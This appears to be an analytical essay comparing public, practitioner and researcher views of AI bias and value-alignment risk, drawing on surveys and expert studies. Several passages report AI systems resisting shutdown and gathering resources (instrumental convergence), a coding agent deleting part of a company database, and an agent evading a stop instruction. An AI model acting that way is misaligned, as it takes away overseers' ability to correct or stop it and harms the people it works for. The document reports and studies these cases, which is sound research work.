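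People can be pessimistic about AI without thinking every danger is likely. Loakman and Lin describe an earlier survey by Brauner and colleagues (2023), which asked 122 members of the German public how they felt about various effects of AI and how likely they thought each was. Considering both answers together, the most pressing concern was threats to cybersecurity. Participants thought threats to their careers and personal lives were unlikely. Pew's question about bias measures only concern, so it doesn't distinguish people who think biased decisions are common from those who think they are rare but terrible.

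Loakman and Lin conclude that the public needs to be better informed about AI and that practitioners should listen more to people outside the industry. Their data only weakly support the first recommendation, because members of the public who worked in technology did not differ significantly from the rest. Familiarity with computing in general did not seem to bring people closer to the practitioners' views. The gap may have more to do with who expects to gain from AI. In Pew's survey, 76% of experts thought AI was more likely to benefit than to harm them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

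### Why equal worry need not mean equal understanding

Pew asked people how concerned they were about "Bias in decisions made by AI" but did not define bias. One person might have thought of a hiring tool that marks down women, another of a chatbot with left-wing opinions, and a third of Gemini's pictures of Black soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms, which had been in the news six months earlier. All three could answer "very concerned" and want conflicting things from AI companies. Even people thinking of the same example can disagree about the baseline for measuring bias.

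The word "decisions" is nearly as vague. When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans in 2026 what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 7% images and videos. None of Pew's categories for the answers was for software that decides on loans or parole, which many researchers who study bias work on. The experts and the public may therefore have been worried about different kinds of AI.

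In the 2024 survey, experts' views varied more by type of decision than the public's did. Among experts, 41% thought AI would do better than people at deciding who gets a loan, but only 19% thought so about hiring. The public's figures were 19% for loans and 11% for hiring. A single question about bias in "decisions" would not show these differences.

The survey also could not show whether people know where bias comes from. Someone who blames prejudiced programmers and someone who blames the training data would give the same answer, although the first might want companies to hire different staff and the second might want them to change their data. Most participants in the face experiments failed to recognise biased data, so people who worry about bias may not be able to recognise it either. A person can still have a good idea of what AI does without knowing how skewed training data affects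 its answers. Loakman and Lin cite a study by Selwyn and Gallo Cordoba, who found in 2020 that most Australians they surveyed had a sufficient working understanding of AI, even if they thought they lacked knowledge.

Questions about wider risks have the same weakness. In 2024, 35% of the public and 20% of experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans within 20 years. The question did not specify how the harm would happen. Criminals could cause it using a system that follows their instructions, or a system could cause it because the aims it had learned were wrong. Only the second is clearly a value-alignment risk, so the 15-point gap does not show that the two groups disagree about alignment.

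Differences between the samples add further doubt. For the full samples, the margins of error were 1.6 points for the public and 3.1 for the experts, which gives a margin for the difference between them of

√(1.6² + 3.1²) ≈ 3.5 points

Even with perfect samples, two identical figures of 55% could hide a real gap of three points in either direction. The larger uncertainty comes from the 88% of experts on the list who did not take part. People who study fairness may have been more likely than others to answer a survey about AI and society, which would raise the figure for bias. Employees of AI companies made up a small part of the sample and may also hold different views. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private companies.

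Small changes to the questions could remove some of this doubt. A pollster could ask half the sample about "bias" and the other half about a specific case, such as software that rates a job application lower because of the applicant's name. If the answers differed, the word "bias" would account for part of the 55%. Pew could also repeat its open question about what comes to mind when people think of AI, this time for "bias in AI", and then ask about the likely cause. The answers could show whether experts and the public think of different things.

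## How practitioners and researchers understand value-alignment risk

People who agree that an AI system is biased can still disagree about what kind of problem it is. Suppose a company's hiring software gives women lower scores than equally qualified men. Someone who studies discrimination may see harm to the women who lose jobs, while the company's engineers see a fault to measure and repair. A philosopher may ask who decided what makes a good applicant. A researcher worried about far more capable systems may see a small example of training that gave a model an aim nobody chose. All of them could call the software misaligned, but they would look for different remedies. For example, correcting the software might satisfy the engineers without helping the women it has already rejected.

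Some people clearly hold several of these understandings at once. Most of the evidence about who holds them comes from small surveys, interviews and reviews of papers.

### Harm to particular people

Many researchers see misaligned AI mainly as something that already harms particular groups. More than 200 people have signed a public statement called *Affirming the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*, including Ruha Benjamin, a professor of African American studies at Princeton, Solon Barocas of Microsoft Research and Cornell University, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio has also warned that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, so a researcher can worry about both present discrimination and future catastrophe. The number of signatures doesn't measure how common the signatories' view is.

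For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks and published some of their written comments. One expert wrote that software for hiring, credit, insurance, health care and criminal justice was spreading without adequate safeguards, and could shut whole groups out of jobs, housing or treatment. A discriminatory system can also be aligned with the government that uses it but not with the people it singles out. Another expert said that some governments choose such systems on purpose, and named the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, among the victims.

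The people harmed are often not users. One expert pointed out that a bank with a biased lending model faces some risk, but the person it refuses a loan is worse off and never uses the software.

Even people who share this view have to choose a baseline. One expert gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function. Some versions give estimates that are too high for certain groups, whose members are then less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The expert asked whether all those deaths should count against the formula, or only the number beyond what would occur under the most likely alternative, such as an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance might not cover. The full count is right for judging how well the formula serves these patients, but a hospital deciding whether to stop using it needs to compare it with the alternative.

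### A defect in a product

Companies usually encounter bias as a fault in their own products. For a 2019 study, Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 machine-learning practitioners and surveyed another 267. Academic researchers had concentrated on correcting algorithms, but practitioners more often tried to fix their data. They frequently learned of serious problems from customer complaints, and many could not check for bias themselves because they had little information about which groups their users belonged to.

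In 2021 Sambasivan and colleagues reported on interviews with 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. They studied "data cascades", in which an early fault in the data causes growing problems later, and found that 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one. The paper's title quotes a practitioner's complaint that everyone wants to do "the model work, not the data work". The researchers blamed the field's incentives, which reward building models much more than collecting and checking data.

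Both studies predate today's chatbots, and the obstacles have partly changed. A team that once collected its own data may now build on another company's model, whose training data it cannot inspect or correct. One of Saeri and colleagues' experts wrote that specialist developers inherit the decisions of the platforms they use, and that many simply turn on the bias detection in Microsoft's Azure service and trust it. The same expert noted that using more computing power to check answers can reduce bias but makes a service more expensive than its competitors. Another expert feared that companies in a hurry would ignore rare cases. This would affect members of small groups most, because they are often rare cases to a model.

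The experts also rated how responsible different groups are for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Companies that develop general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all 24 risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. People affected by AI decisions mostly received ratings of 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the same team, warns that this separation between responsibility and vulnerability weakens the incentive to act, because a developer that slows down to make its product safer pays the cost while everyone else shares the benefit.

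These ratings don't show exactly why the experts hold developers responsible, because the study's definition of responsibility combined the duty to act, the ability to act and a causal role in the harm, and experts gave one rating for all three. An expert could give a developer a 5 for causing a bias or for being the only company able to fix it.

Some experts disagreed with the majority. One argued that users should bear more responsibility for discrimination than the makers of general-purpose models, just as a person who commits a crime with a knife is more to blame than the manufacturer. The comparison fits someone who deliberately asks a model for prejudiced output, but it fits poorly for a recruiter who cannot notice a bias of a few percentage points. The same expert said that nobody can trace a case of discrimination to a particular choice of data. That is usually true of commercial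 models, though experiments on small models have shown the effects of specific changes to the data.

People concerned with disability have also disagreed about whether developers are accountable when AI makes biased decisions. The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) lists the statement that they are among the items that did not reach consensus. A majority may still have supported it, so the list does not contradict the ratings above, but it suggests that the question is less settled than they imply.

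### What users notice

In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) studied 12 people from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities who used language models as research assistants. Two weeks before a workshop, each participant received a digital diary to record times when a model's response did not fit the situation. They noted what they had asked for, how the answer went wrong and what they did about it. In four workshops of about three hours each, participants discussed which values had been at risk and designed ways to respond, using pictures and interface parts such as buttons and sliders.

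The participants experienced misalignment mostly as unexpected answers, failed tasks or awkward social behaviour, and less as a violation of ethical principles. When they looked at these failures more closely, they connected them with values, including research integrity and sustainability. Some of their proposals would let users adjust a model or see how it had interpreted a request, while others involved collective action or deliberately not using AI for a task. Arzberger and colleagues conclude that alignment should continue after training, while people are using the system.

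The researchers recruited all 12 participants through their own academic networks, so the sample is too small and specialised to represent ordinary users. For the diary, they also defined misalignment very broadly, as any answer that did not match what "made sense, felt right, or seemed important" in context, which made a list of everyday failures likely.

Users would also seldom record social bias in such a diary, because many biases are visible only across thousands of answers. Individual users' adjustments could therefore fix many annoying answers without correcting an imbalance between men and women.

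### Whose values a model learns

An engineer who wants to measure misalignment has to decide what a model should align with. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how researchers make that decision. They started from four influential papers on training models with human feedback, found 576 later papers that cited them, and kept 94 that dealt with value alignment in some depth. They read each one and recorded, among other things, whether it defined values, whether it treated them as measurable, and whether it consulted any people.

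Most of the papers did not define values and relied instead on preferences, usually a choice between two answers. This substitution comes from economics, where a common theory holds that people's choices reveal what they value. Smart and colleagues object that it can reduce complicated ideas rooted in a culture, such as justice or piety, to a series of either-or choices. They also worry that the growing use of language models in place of human judges could leave people with fewer ways to challenge a model's values.

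The mathematics of reward training shows how combining preferences can erase a minority's view. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the base model gives both the same probability. A reward model that fits these choices assigns scores whose difference, r(A) − r(B), is the logarithm of 0.6/0.4. With β again as the strength of the reward, the trained model's ideal odds are

P(A) / P(B) = e^(β(r(A) − r(B))) = (0.6 / 0.4)^β

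With β = 1, the model gives answer A 60% of the time, matching the share of people who prefer it. With β = 5, it gives answer A 88% of the time. If the 40% who prefer B come mostly from one religion or region, their preferred answer now appears only 12% of the time, even though the developer recorded every choice accurately and did not intend to exclude anyone.

The finding about preferences is less surprising given how the papers were sampled. All four starting papers helped establish training on feedback about which answers are better, and papers that cite them are likely to use similar methods. A sample that began with philosophers' work on alignment might have produced a different result. The lack of definitions is harder to explain by the sampling, and McKinlay and colleagues also found definitions missing or shallow after searching a general database of publications.

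Companies now sell alignment as a feature. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company said its training method aligned them with human values. Buyers who rely on such a claim need to know which values the company means and how to tell if the model departs from them.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that asking whether a system is aligned makes no sense without asking for whom, and how much alignment is enough. LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, borrows the principal–agent problem from economics. A principal, such as an employer, hands a task to an agent, such as an employee, who may have different aims or know things the principal does not. In LaCroix's version, the agent is an AI system, and the principals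 can include its developers, its users and everyone its decisions affect.

Misalignment can then arise in three ways. The system's formal objective may differ from what people want, people may be unable to see or check what the system is doing, or the principals may want different things. Crime-prediction software can fail in all three ways at once. It learns from arrests instead of crimes. Developers, police and local residents know different things about how it works, and the residents it affects most have the least power to correct it. Better data would help with the objective but not give residents any say. LaCroix therefore concludes that alignment is mainly a matter of governance, meaning the institutions that set a system's objectives, check its results and let affected people object.

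This account is more useful for locating a problem than for measuring it. Almost every user of a large model knows less about it than its developer does, so unequal information alone cannot distinguish a dangerous system from an ordinary one. LaCroix also says that an AI system has no values of its own, only objectives that people program. That describes formal objectives, but models also learn values that nobody programmed, as when GPT-4o praised Nazi ideology after training on insecure code.

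### Aims that nobody chose

Some researchers use "alignment" mainly for the danger that a capable system will pursue aims that no person gave it. One of their central arguments is that systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, a tendency called instrumental convergence. For example, a system whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to sell as many shoes as possible would both fail if someone switched them off, and both would do better with more money and computers. Each therefore has a reason to resist being switched off and to gather resources, even if its training data contain no hostility to people.

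The argument applies only to systems that pursue goals over time and understand their situation well enough to protect those goals. Experts disagree about whether AI systems will be like that. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% replied.

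Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in the "controllable tool" cluster tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always switch it off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. The next table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement and the average answer in three professions, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

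| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
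| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The professions differed little on whether such drives will emerge, but far more on whether people could simply turn the system off. This suggests that much of the dispute is about how well people would cope with a badly behaved system.

In Field's results, 77% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though the abstract gives the figure as 78%. Since 43% thought those risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, so the clusters overlap. Holding both views is reasonable, because a risk can deserve attention and still be smaller than the strongest warnings suggest.

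According to the survey's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. In the results, however, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, which is still low for an idea so important to the debate.

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research, not because they reject its premises. Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. Field also had each participant read a short passage, either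 one of three warnings about technology or a news article that did not mention catastrophe, and opinions barely changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that more information would settle the dispute.

The comparisons between professions are even weaker. The published percentages are consistent with 86 people having given their job, including 8 safety researchers and 14 people who worked in industry. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the study. With 14 people, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the table provides little evidence about practitioners in general.

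None of Field's nine statements mentioned discrimination, so the survey cannot show whether the two clusters differ in how much they worry about it. Some written answers fitted neither cluster. One participant was more worried about companies using AI unethically than about AI turning on people, and another was more worried about slow damage such as fake news and growing inequality.

The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study also disagreed about whether AI systems have goals. One blamed harm on "human values imprinted into the model" rather than on the model's own goals, which resembles the explanation that social bias comes from training data. Another replied with the example of a coding agent that had deleted part of a company's database while working through a task list it had written for itself. This expert argued that the agent had pursued an aim that conflicted with its user's, whether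 or not machines have minds. A third expected many specialised systems, each pursuing a narrow goal such as profit or users' attention, to cause more damage over the next five years than a single superintelligent system.

### How experts rate discrimination and misaligned goals

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times without knowing who gave which answer. After each of the first two rounds, in September and October 2025, the experts saw how everyone had answered and why, and could revise their answers. This method lets experts learn from each other's reasons without deferring to the most famous among them. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

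For each risk in their own field, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. If an expert gives probability p₁ to the lowest level, p₂ to the next, and so on, the expected severity is

severity = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. The five highest averages, between 3.44 and 3.49, were for dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Neither discrimination nor misaligned goals was among them.

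The experts estimated about a 17% chance that misaligned goals would lead to catastrophe if companies and governments carry on as they are, and a 9% chance if they take practical, affordable precautions. Even with those precautions, they put the chance at 5% or more for all 24 risks, though only five remained above 10%. Discrimination was not one of the five, so its estimate must be between 5% and 10%, like that for misaligned goals.

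All these probabilities may be too high. The researchers acknowledge that specialists tend to consider extreme outcomes more likely than skilled forecasters do, and these specialists were rating the dangers they had chosen to study.

The scale also suits some harms better than others. One expert expected biased decisions in areas such as recruitment and lending to cost more than $2 billion a year. Over five years that is at least $10 billion, which is the top of the range for "severe" financial harm but only a tenth of the threshold for "catastrophic". Discrimination usually does its damage through a very large number of decisions, few of which would seem disastrous, so a low rank on a scale designed around disasters would not show that the harm is small.

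In a separate question, all the experts could choose up to three risks that worried them most. If they had all chosen three and spread their choices evenly, each risk would have received 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with only 26.8%, so no single risk dominated. Discrimination and misaligned goals were again outside the top five. But one expert chose unequal performance between groups as a top concern because biased systems already influence court decisions, organ allocation and emergency care, and can do harm without "speculative breakthroughs".

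The study's categories make discrimination and misaligned goals look more separate than they are. It defined misaligned goals as including AI that acts against "ethical standards", so software that discriminates when its developer doesn't want it to could count as misaligned, but discrimination had its own category. The panel also represents researchers better than practitioners. Among those who named their type of employer, 69% worked at universities or other research organisations, 13% at ordinary companies and 4% at companies that build the most advanced models.

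### Whether distant dangers crowd out present ones

Some critics fear that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts people from discrimination that is already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a threat to human survival, described its immediate harms, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much different risks worried them.

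Headlines about human survival made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more overall. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide among the dangers of AI. Bengio's signature on the statement about discrimination is a small example of the same point.

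The experiments do not show whether distraction happens in institutions. People can worry about two things at once, but research funders have limited money and parliamentary committees can hold only a limited number of hearings. Reading a few headlines in an experiment is also very different from being exposed to years of news coverage. To test for distraction in institutions, researchers would have to track budgets, laws and newspaper coverage over time, and check whether spending on bias fell as interest in catastrophe rose or whether both grew together.

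### No common set of questions

None of these studies used the same questions about alignment for the public, practitioners and technical researchers. The surveys by Pew and by Loakman and Lin included the public but had no questions about alignment. Field's survey and the Delphi study left out the public, and Arzberger and colleagues worked with 12 researchers.

Combining the existing results cannot fill this gap. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that researchers "should be concerned" about catastrophic risks, while in Pew's, 55% reported their own concern about bias. The difference between those figures could come from who was surveyed, which risk they were asked about, or how the question was worded.

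A useful survey would present the same few cases to the public, practitioners and researchers, such as a hiring model that marks down women and a software agent that evades an instruction to stop. Respondents would then say whether each case is a failure of alignment, what probably caused it and who should fix it. The survey would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference between two groups when opinion is evenly split. Recruiting that many members of the public is easy, but practitioners are much harder to recruit because they are busy, aren't listed in any complete public register and may need their employer's permission to answer.
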